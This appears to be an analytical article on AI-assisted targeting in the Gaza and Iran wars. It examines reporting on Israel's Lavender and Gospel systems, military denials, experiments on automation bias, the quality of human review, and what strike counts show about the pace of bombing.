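According to the Israeli newspaper Maariv, The Guardian said its investigation for *NAZA* rests on classified documents and more than 100 sources. It also called the description of the 24 interviewees as junior officers "false". Documents would be much stronger evidence than testimony, but The Guardian was defending its own film, and the total doesn't show how many of the sources knew anything about Lavender.

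The Washington Post offers the best independent check on +972 Magazine's reporting. The Post did its own interviews and learned things that +972 had not reported, such as the audits of Unit 8200's language software, though some people may have spoken to both outlets.

The New York Times also did its own reporting, mostly on other subjects. In October 2023 it reported that the army was tracking phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. Human Rights Watch later found data resembling that system's, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of an Israeli military website, but could not confirm where the data came from. The evacuation tool therefore has better documentary support than Lavender. The Times also reported that an audio tool helped the army find the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, whom it was already hunting, before the strike on him. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages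 AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* retells that account.

The reporting closest to Abraham's came from the Times in December 2024. The paper reported, based on military records and its own interviews, that an order of October 7, 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports the casualty limits that Abraham's sources described, but not their figures for Lavender's errors or the time officers spent on each name.

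### Statements from before the war

Some of the best corroboration comes from officers who promoted the technology before anyone accused the army of misusing it. The head of Unit 8200's AI center, identified only as Colonel Yoav, spoke at a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. The Jerusalem Post quotes his outline of the method, which was to take a known group, work out its circle of personal contacts, calculate relevant features and rank the results. Abraham's sources described Lavender in similar terms 14 months later.

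Reports of the talk differ on whether the system searched among known militants or among civilians. Ynet wrote that it had found leaders of rocket units in "a large pool of known militants". That is much less dangerous than looking for unknown militants among civilians, because anyone wrongly identified would still be a militant. But Human Rights Watch quotes Yoav's presentation as describing a tool "for finding new terrorists", which suggests that the system looked for unknown militants.

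Yoav credited the AI tools of his unit, Unit 8200, with 200 new targets in the war of May 2021. Former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day implies more than five times as many over the whole war. This suggests that "the machine" Kochavi praised included much more than Unit 8200's software. Kochavi's interview is therefore good evidence that the army had learned to produce targets faster, but it is little help in judging how much of the increase came from AI.

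In his 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to +972 Magazine. So he saw approval as a source of delay more than two years before officers described approving names in seconds. He still wanted people involved, though. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, in The National Interest, reports that he thought a machine could create information from big data better than humans but had limited understanding. Because the book describes what Sariel wanted to build, it can't establish what the army built or how it used it.

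Gospel is easier to document. Human Rights Watch found articles from 2020 and 2023 on the Israeli military's website that describe a tool closely resembling Gospel, and the 2023 article names it. Israel Defense listed Gospel among the army's existing AI systems nine months before +972 Magazine's first investigation. The army was also open about the tool's purpose. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes a military statement about increasing "the productions of targets large-scale".

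### What the military denies

The IDF does not dispute that Lavender exists. Four days after Abraham's article appeared, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyze information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). The dispute is over what the software does and how much officers relied on it.

The main denials come from the April 2024 statement in The Guardian and a seven-point response to *NAZA* that Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, published in full:

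| The IDF's words | What this denies | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| It "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", or one that tries to predict who is a terrorist (2024) | Current use of AI to score people | Use earlier in the war, and scoring by software that the IDF does not class as AI |
| Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" (2024) | That a name in the database was enough for a strike | Whether officers approved names from it after a very brief check |
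| "Artificial intelligence has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF" (2026) | Strikes on targets that no person had approved | How long that person looked, and at what evidence |
| "Binding IDF directives have never granted automatic authorization for strikes" that put a fixed number of civilians at risk (2026) | Standing permission in binding directives | Temporary orders, and upper limits within which an officer still had to approve each strike |

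Yoav's talk is evidence against the first denial. The other denials can be true even if the officers' testimony is accurate, because the officers also said that people approved the strikes. Neither statement mentions the 90 percent accuracy check or the 20-second review, so both claims still lack a specific official answer. An army may withhold such details for security reasons, so the omission is not an admission.

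The IDF responded much more directly to the allegation that commanders approved a strike they expected to kill around 500 civilians. It said it had never "planned, approved or carried out" a strike with anything close to that number of expected deaths. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the allegation comes from one anonymous person in *NAZA*, whose service and role cannot be independently verified. Without the strike's file, the only evidence is this person's account and the army's denial.

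The IDF also objects that intelligence personnel usually see only the "limited, initial stages" of targeting and speculate about the rest. This is a serious objection to claims about what senior commanders approved, but a weaker one to claims about Lavender's threshold, accuracy check and review time, because intelligence staff did that work themselves. The IDF also says that the film left out the legal advisers, planners and commanders who handle later stages, and that the directors never asked it to respond to their allegations before release (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*). Testimony from the advisers, planners and commanders could show that they rejected many proposals, which would mean that errors at the intelligence stage were less deadly.

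### A database or a decision-maker

Some critics think journalists have mistaken an analyst's reference tool for something that makes decisions. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were only inputs to the decisions of operational commanders. That accurately describes the formal procedure, but an input can determine the outcome if the people who receive it barely examine it. Calling Lavender a database therefore does not answer the officers' main complaint.

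Not all of the army's defenders accept that description. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026), an opinion piece on the same Israeli news site, treats Lavender as a targeting system and defends it as a necessity. Neustein argues that Israel was fighting on several fronts, had hostages to rescue and faced foreign pressure to finish quickly, and that human analysts could not produce tens of thousands of precise targets in a few weeks.

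*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, revises its author's earlier view that a model like Gospel had a limited role in targeting. The author had argued this after the first reports on Gospel, but later reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. The article concludes that the army seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

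Other critics question the journalists' methods. *The Real “NAZA”* (O'Donoghue, 2026), published by the pro-Israel media-monitoring group HonestReporting, accuses the directors of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president and making unsubstantiated allegations about cases at the International Criminal Court. *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (Mohr, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the same outlets' report on a leaked database of dead fighters. If these charges are right, they are a reason to be more careful with claims that only Abraham's team has reported, but they don't affect Yoav's talk or the Post's interviews.

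A different criticism is that talk of AI distracts from the people who set the policy. Abraham and his co-director, Rachel Szor, write that their film concerns orders and policies. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a cabinet exchange reported by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

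The exchange supports Ben Daniel's view that the demand for bombing came before the software's output. In the officers' accounts, people also made the most important choices, including targeting junior militants at home and lowering Lavender's threshold. A headline that attributes the deaths to an algorithm makes it harder to see who was responsible for those choices.

Ben Daniel writes that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. Neustein believes that without Lavender the army would have given up on individual targets and flattened whole areas. They agree that software produced targets faster than people could, but disagree about what commanders would have done with too few targets. Netanyahu's reported order to continue bombing whether or not there were approved targets lends some support to Neustein's prediction, but it doesn't show that the air force would have obeyed.

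### The main claims, graded

In this table, "documented" means the military has confirmed the claim or published evidence for it. "One group" means the claim comes from people who spoke to Abraham and his colleagues, however many outlets repeated it.

| Claim | Grade | Basis | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel exists and proposes targets | Documented | The military's website and statements | Logs of its proposals and analysts' decisions, to show how much it contributed |
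| Lavender exists and holds intelligence on suspected militants | Documented | The IDF's 2024 and 2026 statements | Its technical specification, to show what else it does |
| Lavender, or software linked to it, scores people | Several independent sources, though the IDF denies it | The six officers, the Post's interviews and Yoav's talk | The scoring program and its documentation |
| Where's Daddy signals when a listed person comes home | Independent sources, but only two | The officers, and Human Rights Watch, which confirmed a tool with this function | Alert logs, matched with strike times |
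| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | One group | Four of the six officers | Dated copies of the list, with the threshold used each day |
| About 10 percent of the marks were wrong | One group | The officers' account of an internal check | The sample, the checkers' instructions and their results |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a name | One group | One officer's estimate; the Post's sources also described weak checks but not this figure | The times at which users opened and approved each file |
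| Officers could risk 15 to 20 civilians to kill a junior militant | Several independent sources, though the IDF denies automatic authorization | Two of the officers, and the Times's report of a limit of 20 per strike | The orders from October 2023 and the estimate in each strike file |
| Commanders approved a strike expected to kill about 500 civilians | One group, and the IDF denies it | One person in *NAZA* | The file for that strike |
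| AI selected targets that no human approved | Contradicted | The officers and the IDF both describe human approval | Approval logs for every strike |

The army probably has most of these records, because software of this kind usually stores who approved a file and when. The error rate would still be hard to determine, because the staff who checked the sample may have used too broad a definition of a militant. An outside investigator would need to find out what each person in the sample did.

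## How closely people check recommended targets

Israeli and American officials say that a human approves every strike, and the officers who criticize Lavender don't dispute it. But how much that person checks can vary. An officer may see only the recommendation, perhaps a name, a score and a button to accept it, or may examine the evidence behind it, for example by playing the intercepted call or finding out when anyone last confirmed what a building contains. An officer who finds the evidence weak also needs the time and authority to refuse. An approval log records that somebody saw the recommendation, but not whether that person looked at any evidence or could have refused.

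### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice. An officer might approve a strike on a tractor that the software labeled a military truck. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software raised no alert. An officer might not look for a family in a house because no warning appeared. Checking recommendations carefully doesn't prevent a related danger described in War on the Rocks (2026), that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice.

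Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Both have cost lives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two accidents that killed three people in 2003 partly to errors in the automated identification system of Patriot air-defense missiles and an organizational habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

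### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made this advice right or wrong at random.

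People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The survey measured the effect poorly among people who know a lot about AI, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered its quiz questions about AI correctly. Few of the people rated most knowledgeable and experienced can therefore have known much about how AI works.

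Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. They had 135 volunteers in a laboratory and 423 online play drone operators, and reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images for less than a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteer answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

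Volunteers reversed their judgment 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online when the robot's answer differed from theirs. They almost never changed their minds when it matched. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 percent on first answers to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance.

The volunteers behind these alarming figures had little reason to trust their own answers. They rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100, nobody told them how often they or the robot were right, and they could not look at the symbols again. In that position, it is reasonable to defer to a partner who may have seen the symbols better. The experiment is therefore most informative about people who can see a recommendation but can't check it, which is close to how the Israeli officers described working with Lavender's lists.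 Volunteers still showed some reluctance to kill, since they changed "civilian" to "enemy" less readily than "enemy" to "civilian".

### Cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups raised the estimates to 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

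The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. Skill at the task may also have contributed. In practice, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

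The cadet study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That comparison is probably unsound. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of these as rejections. But cadets who were usually right in practice must often have agreed with the correct advice from the start, so the count seems to include many trials in which they had no wrong answer to change.

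In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 81 trainee officers in Australia film of a stranger near a fellow soldier and asked them to decide whether to shoot. The stranger carried a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some of the film had a correct or incorrect label, like those that image-recognition software draws, and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions, even when the researchers darkened and blurred the film for a second group of 27.

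The object the stranger held mattered far more than the label. In the clear film, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated that the chance of a correct decision fell from 94 percent for a rifle to 32 percent for an oddly shaped camera. An accurate label should have helped with the camera, but the trainees seem to have relied on what they saw. With only 27 people, however, the blurred round could easily have missed a moderate effect.

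*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the experiment closest to real targeting. They built a replica of a targeting decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that they approved strikes more readily if a human intelligence officer, and not software, had supplied the information. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

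The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but it doesn't show that they check proposals from either one well. If participants had approved 80 percent of the proposals from people and 70 percent of those from software, they would have shown aversion to the software and could still have approved most of the bad proposals. To measure how well participants check, researchers would need to include proposals they knew to be wrong and count how many were refused.

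People's own accounts also suggest distrust. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral choices, several participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported blindly following the robot. But people often don't notice how much advice has influenced them, so these accounts are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers.

### What a simulation leaves out

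Experiments like these can show that wrong advice changes people's answers, and under what conditions, but not how often this happens in a targeting cell at war. The rate there could be higher or lower. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which tested people on matching faces, points out that volunteers may agree with an AI more readily because their mistakes have no consequences. Trained staff who know that a mistake could kill a family may be more careful. But the volunteers in the aircraft and drone experiments made only 10 or 12 decisions each, while an intelligence officer may go through hundreds of names on little sleep, with superiors demanding more targets.

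The software's reliability also affects how closely people check its recommendations. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was right only about half the time. Real systems are presumably right more often, which can make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just found nine good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the tenth closely, and Lavender's users believed about nine in ten of its marks were correct.

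Soldiers may also have instructions on how far to trust the machine, while volunteers decide for themselves. If standard procedure requires staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedure are at fault, and training individual officers to resist automation bias won't fix the problem.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Israeli officers said the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence. One told +972 Magazine that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure it belonged to a man.

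Checking that a target is male catches few mistakes. If a tenth of 37,000 names were wrong and half of the wrong names belonged to women, the check would remove 1,850 wrong names and leave 1,850. It probably removed far fewer, because most of the civilians Lavender reportedly misidentified as militants, such as police officers, were presumably men.

The short check saved a great deal of work. This table shows how long it would take to review all 37,000 names once:

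| Time per name | One officer | 100 officers working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | about 3,100 hours | 4 days |
| 20 minutes | about 12,300 hours | 15 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 46 days |

Twenty minutes might be enough to read a summary and listen to a few calls. The army's target center had hundreds of officers and soldiers, so it could probably have done reviews of that length if it accepted some delay or took people off other work. It also needed to review only the names it meant to attack, which would have reduced the total. But the list kept changing, and some files would have needed another review when new intelligence arrived.

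The Israeli military, by contrast, says its analysts must independently verify every target, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Tal Mimran, a specialist in law and military technology who has taken part in deliberations over targets, told SIGNAL Media that after a system locates a target, a team of experts weighs the intelligence, risks, military gain and legality. His account and the officer's could both be accurate if teams of experts reviewed some targets, such as buildings and senior commanders, while junior militants were approved from a list without that review.

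In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues also call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite a Washington Post investigation, but some of its sources said that soldiers had skipped confirmation altogether. The footnote's explanation doesn't rule out the 20-second account, because commanders can accept low confidence scores while officers also check targets quickly.

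American statements contain less detail. In a post of March 11, 2026, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In the next sentence, he wrote that AI tools can turn processes that used to take hours or days "into seconds", but he did not specify which processes. If software gathers the data in seconds, officers have more time to examine it, but if they also review the result in seconds, they can't have examined much. We therefore can't tell from the promise whether human control is "meaningful", the word that recurs in legal debates about such systems.

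### Remedies and their evidence

One remedy is to show officers the evidence for a recommendation and how certain the software is. RUSI suggests giving a percentage with each identification and seeking confirmation from other intelligence unless the figure is close to 100 percent, and preferably even then. This works only if the percentage is accurate. The US Air Force's experimental missile detector gave greatly inflated scores, which would have made reviewers more confident in its mistakes.

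Explanations also have a mixed record. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026), some measures against overreliance seem to make it worse by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does. In *Black Box Warfare*, the added detail made personnel as willing to approve strikes based on the software's information as strikes based on a human officer's. Whether that is an improvement or a danger depends on whether the software's information is sound.

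A short description of a system can change how people treat it. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right in this experiment, although trusting a well-tested adviser is normally sensible. Officers who hear that a system is 90 percent accurate could also trust it too much if the figure came from a stricter decision threshold or an earlier stage of the war.

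Another approach is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomized experiment with trainee teachers, supports this. But the volunteers in the drone simulation also answered first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. A first judgment probably protects people from misleading advice only if they had good evidence for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance, though the task was to plan healthy meals.

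With a system like Lavender, it is difficult to have analysts judge a person before they see the software's recommendation, because they open a person's file only after the software has marked that person. Staff could instead hide the scores and mix in files on people the software had not marked. An analyst who approved unmarked people as targets as often as marked ones would not be adding much. This test would require the army to do many more reviews.

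A second reviewer, like a second source of intelligence, helps only if the second's mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose each reviewer would catch half of 3,700 wrong names. Working independently, they would together miss about 925. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already approved a name, they could together miss close to 1,850, as many as one reviewer would miss alone. Reviewing the whole list a second time, at 20 minutes a name, would add 12,300 hours.

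Supervisors could measure the quality of review directly by planting realistic files on people they knew to be civilians, blocking any strike on them, and counting how many files the officers approved. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If officers rejected all 100 planted files, the true rate of wrongful approval would probably be below 3 percent. If they approved 80, the review would be little more than a formality. The files would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, since files on obviously innocent people would make the test too easy.

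Armies could also record every refusal, with the reason and the evidence the officer opened. The refusal rate would be the most informative single figure on human review, but armed forces almost never publish it. If a tenth of the names on a list were wrong and officers refused only 1 percent, they must have missed at least nine-tenths of the errors. A refusal rate of 10 percent would be harder to interpret, because officers might have removed every wrong name or refused names at random, leaving the list no more accurate. Officers would also refuse some strikes for reasons unrelated to identity, such as bad weather or a shortage of bombs. To tell these cases apart, auditors would need to check a random sample of both the approved and the refused names.

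Keeping such records could discourage officers from refusing targets if their superiors can see who refused, especially when those superiors are shouting for more targets, as B.'s were. The auditors would therefore have to work outside that chain of command.

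## Strike counts and the pace of bombing

Armed forces that keep their refusal rates secret are often quick to announce how many targets they have hit. In Gaza in 2023 and Iran in 2026 the totals were very high, and both critics and admirers of AI-assisted targeting credit the software. Earlier campaigns give some idea of how much it could have contributed:

| Campaign | Reported total | Days | Average per day | Unit and who counted |
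|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | about 19,900 | 30 | 660 | Aim points, US Air Force |
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 | Targets, press compilation |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 190 | Targets, press compilation |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 | Targets, press compilation |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 | Targets, press compilation |
| Gaza, 2023, first five days | 2,687 | 5 | 537 | Targets, Israeli military |
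| Gaza, 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 | Targets, Israeli military |
| Iran, 2026, first day | over 1,000 | 1 | over 1,000 | Targets, press reports |
| Iran, 2026 | over 13,000 | 38 | 342 | Targets, White House |

+972 Magazine compiled the Gaza figures for its investigation of Gospel, and Klare reports the White House's count for Iran. The Iraq figure comes from a statistical summary the US Air Force issued in April 2003.

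Israel's daily pace was lower in 2021, when its new target center was already at work, than in 2012. The coalition in Iraq had no machine learning to recommend targets, yet it hit more points per day than the number of targets Israel or the United States later averaged. It had a very large air force, an invading army that kept calling for support, and a large targeting staff, including the 2,000 people often compared with Maven's 20. Software that replaces staff can leave the number of strikes unchanged.

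### Targets, strikes and munitions

A target can be one man or an entire air base. Planners divide a large target into aim points, the exact spots that weapons should hit. Suppose four aircraft drop 20 bombs on 12 aim points at an air base, and one of them returns a week later to drop four more on the repaired runway. The air force has hit one target, or two if it counts the second attack separately. It has carried out two strikes if a strike means a mission, or five if it means one aircraft's attack, and it has used 24 munitions. Adding these numbers would count the same bombs several times.

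The number of munitions used per target also differs between wars. Israel said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first five days of the 2023 war, or 2.2 for each target. In Iraq the coalition used about 29,200 munitions, or 1.5 for each aim point. Ukraine's 200,218 confirmed hits in June 2026 far exceed the count for any campaign in the table, but many of those hits were on single soldiers or drones.

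Commentators often report counts of targets as counts of strikes. The White House counted 13,000 targets in Iran. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, speaking on the Council on Foreign Relations panel, described them as 13,000 "strikes" conducted "with AI assistance", although the published count does not show how many of the targets Maven had found or ranked. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), dates the same total to the one-month mark instead of day 38, which would raise the daily average by about a quarter.

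The meaning of a label can also change from one war to the next. Israel struck nine "power targets" in 2021, all of them high-rises. In October 2023 it reported 182 in Shuja'iyya and 312 in Al-Furqan, two neighborhoods of Gaza City. The army probably applied the term to many more kinds of building than before.

### How a target bank runs out

If an air force strikes targets faster than its analysts prepare them, its target bank eventually runs out. A bank of B targets lasts B / (a − p) days, where a is the number struck per day and p is the number of new ones prepared per day. If a hypothetical air force has 2,000 targets banked and strikes 400 a day, the bank lasts five days when analysts add one target a day, almost seven when they add 100, and 20 when they add 300. After that, the air force can strike only what the analysts produce each day. Faster production therefore matters much more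 in the second month of a war than in the first week.

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Israel ran out of targets of military value in Gaza after about three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, at 100 to 200 attacks a day. The 2021 case is puzzling because "the machine" was reportedly producing 100 new targets a day by then. At the average pace of 136 attacks a day, the target bank should have shrunk by only 36 a day. Perhaps the bank started small, or the machine started late. The sources' phrase "of military value" also suggests that many of the new targets may not have been worth bombing.

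When software removes the shortage of targets, another limit, such as the time needed to approve them, sets the pace of bombing. Suppose 20 teams each take half an hour to approve a target and work eight hours a day. Together they can approve 320 targets a day. If software proposes 600, the other 280 wait unless commanders add teams or cut the review to 15 minutes. Jack Shanahan, who led Maven in its early years, warned on the same panel that heavy pressure for more targets could lead to rubber-stamping. If approval no longer limits the pace, the limit may be the supply of aircraft or bombs. At Israel's early ratio, 400 targets a day require almost 900 bombs. An army with enough of both can keep bombing until its leaders decide to stop.

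In the first days of the 2023 war, target approval apparently limited the pace of bombing. By Ben Daniel's account of a cabinet exchange, the air force had struck 1,500 targets in about 48 hours when Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the army didn't have enough approved targets to reach 5,000.

In another retelling, *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2025) writes that Halevi reported 1,500 targets a day. That contradicts the army's own count, since two such days would exceed the 2,687 targets it reported for the first five. Ben Daniel's version is consistent with that count and implies that the pace fell from 750 a day in the first two days to about 400 in the next three, just after the prime minister had demanded more. A shrinking target bank would explain the drop,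 but so would tired crews or an exceptional first effort.

Over the following 30 days Israel averaged about 410 targets a day. Ben Daniel writes that the shortage had disappeared by then, partly because of AI. This sustained pace is the best evidence in the strike counts that the software had an effect, because a much slower pace had emptied the target bank within weeks in earlier wars. But 100 new targets a day, the rate claimed for 2021, would have supplied only 3,500 of the 15,000. The rest must have come from the old bank, faster production, repeat attacks or the ground troops who entered Gaza in late October and called for air and artillery support.

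### War aims, rules and old lists

Israel's aims changed at the same time as its tools. Its earlier operations aimed to weaken or deter Hamas, but in 2023 the government set out to eradicate it. On October 9 the army's spokesman said, "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy." Because the government wanted a much larger war, the number of strikes would have risen even without new software.

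Changes in the rules also contributed to the increase. Israel struck about 400 more targets a day in the first five days of the 2023 war than it had in 2021, and about 265 of those, or two-thirds, were power targets. Officers had created that category years before, so the decision to attack it on this scale explains more of the early jump than any improvement in finding targets. The share is approximate because the meaning of "power target" has shifted.

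Dropping precautions also saves time and does not require AI. In earlier operations, according to a source who had worked on such targets, emptying a tower took two to three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks. The air force's chief of staff said in 2023 that the army no longer fired warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". When commanders accept more civilian deaths per strike, previously unusable target files immediately become usable without AI or new intelligence.

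Stockpiles are harder to assess because neither Israel nor the United States publishes full figures for them. They do matter, since one of the officers who described Lavender said Israel stopped bombing junior militants' homes mainly to save munitions.

In Iran, target lists compiled before the war are the strongest alternative to software as an explanation for the pace of bombing. The White House counted about 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, some 1,500 in its air defenses and over 2,000 in its command and control. Factories and headquarters don't move, and American intelligence had decades to map them. The Minab school's file had a label about ten years out of date, so at least some of the list was old. The 1,000 targets of the first day are therefore weak evidence of how quickly Maven finds targets, because planners could have prepared most of them before the war. Maven may still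 have helped to rank them and assign weapons. Its role in finding targets would be clearer from later strikes on launchers and vehicles that nobody could have listed in advance, but the White House did not count those separately.

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, credits decades of investment, infrastructure and skilled personnel for the American military's ability to use AI at all. So another army could buy the same program and see a much smaller increase in strikes, though the software may still have contributed to the American rise.

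Even so, in July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the campaign, told the White House and the Pentagon that the American target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. O'Connor recalls similar remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. Software can find hidden missile depots sooner, but it can't increase the number of depots. The length of a list also depends heavily on what a military counts as a target. In Gaza the supply of targets lasted longer partly because commanders had made the home of every suspected militant a potential target, and Israel put Hamas's strength at about 30,000.

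### Volume and strategic success

Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when these did not bring victory in the war with Iran. Feldstein thinks targeting systems maximize the number of potential targets without addressing whether hitting them will achieve anything. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) found in June that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time aided by AI.

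Israel had similar doubts about its own bombing. A security source said that destroying towers in 2021 to put pressure on Hamas "didn't work". In late November 2023, after striking well over 15,000 targets, the army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed militants. Many of those targets were tunnels, launchers and buildings, so the army wasn't trying to kill a militant with each one, but the figures still show that a target count is a poor measure of damage to the enemy.

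American officials make a different case for speed. Klare reports their view that selecting and reselecting targets quickly let US forces disable Iran's capabilities and keep it from rebuilding them. The argument is strongest for mobile missile launchers. If a crew needs 15 minutes to fire and drive away, cutting the kill chain from 20 minutes to ten creates a chance of hitting a launcher that would otherwise escape every time. The gain comes from shortening the delay for each target, so it could be large even if the number of strikes per day stayed the same or fell. The right measure would be the share of launchers destroyed before they fired again, which can't be calculated from the 13,000 total.

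Both sides may be right about Iran. Shanahan said that its conventional forces were "decimated right off the bat", so the early strikes evidently did a lot of military damage. But Iran had chosen to fight differently, using thousands of cheap drones to wage what he called an economic war. He said the drones had no AI, as far as anyone could tell. Faster strikes on launchers and radars helped much less against that strategy.

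### Isolating the effect of the software

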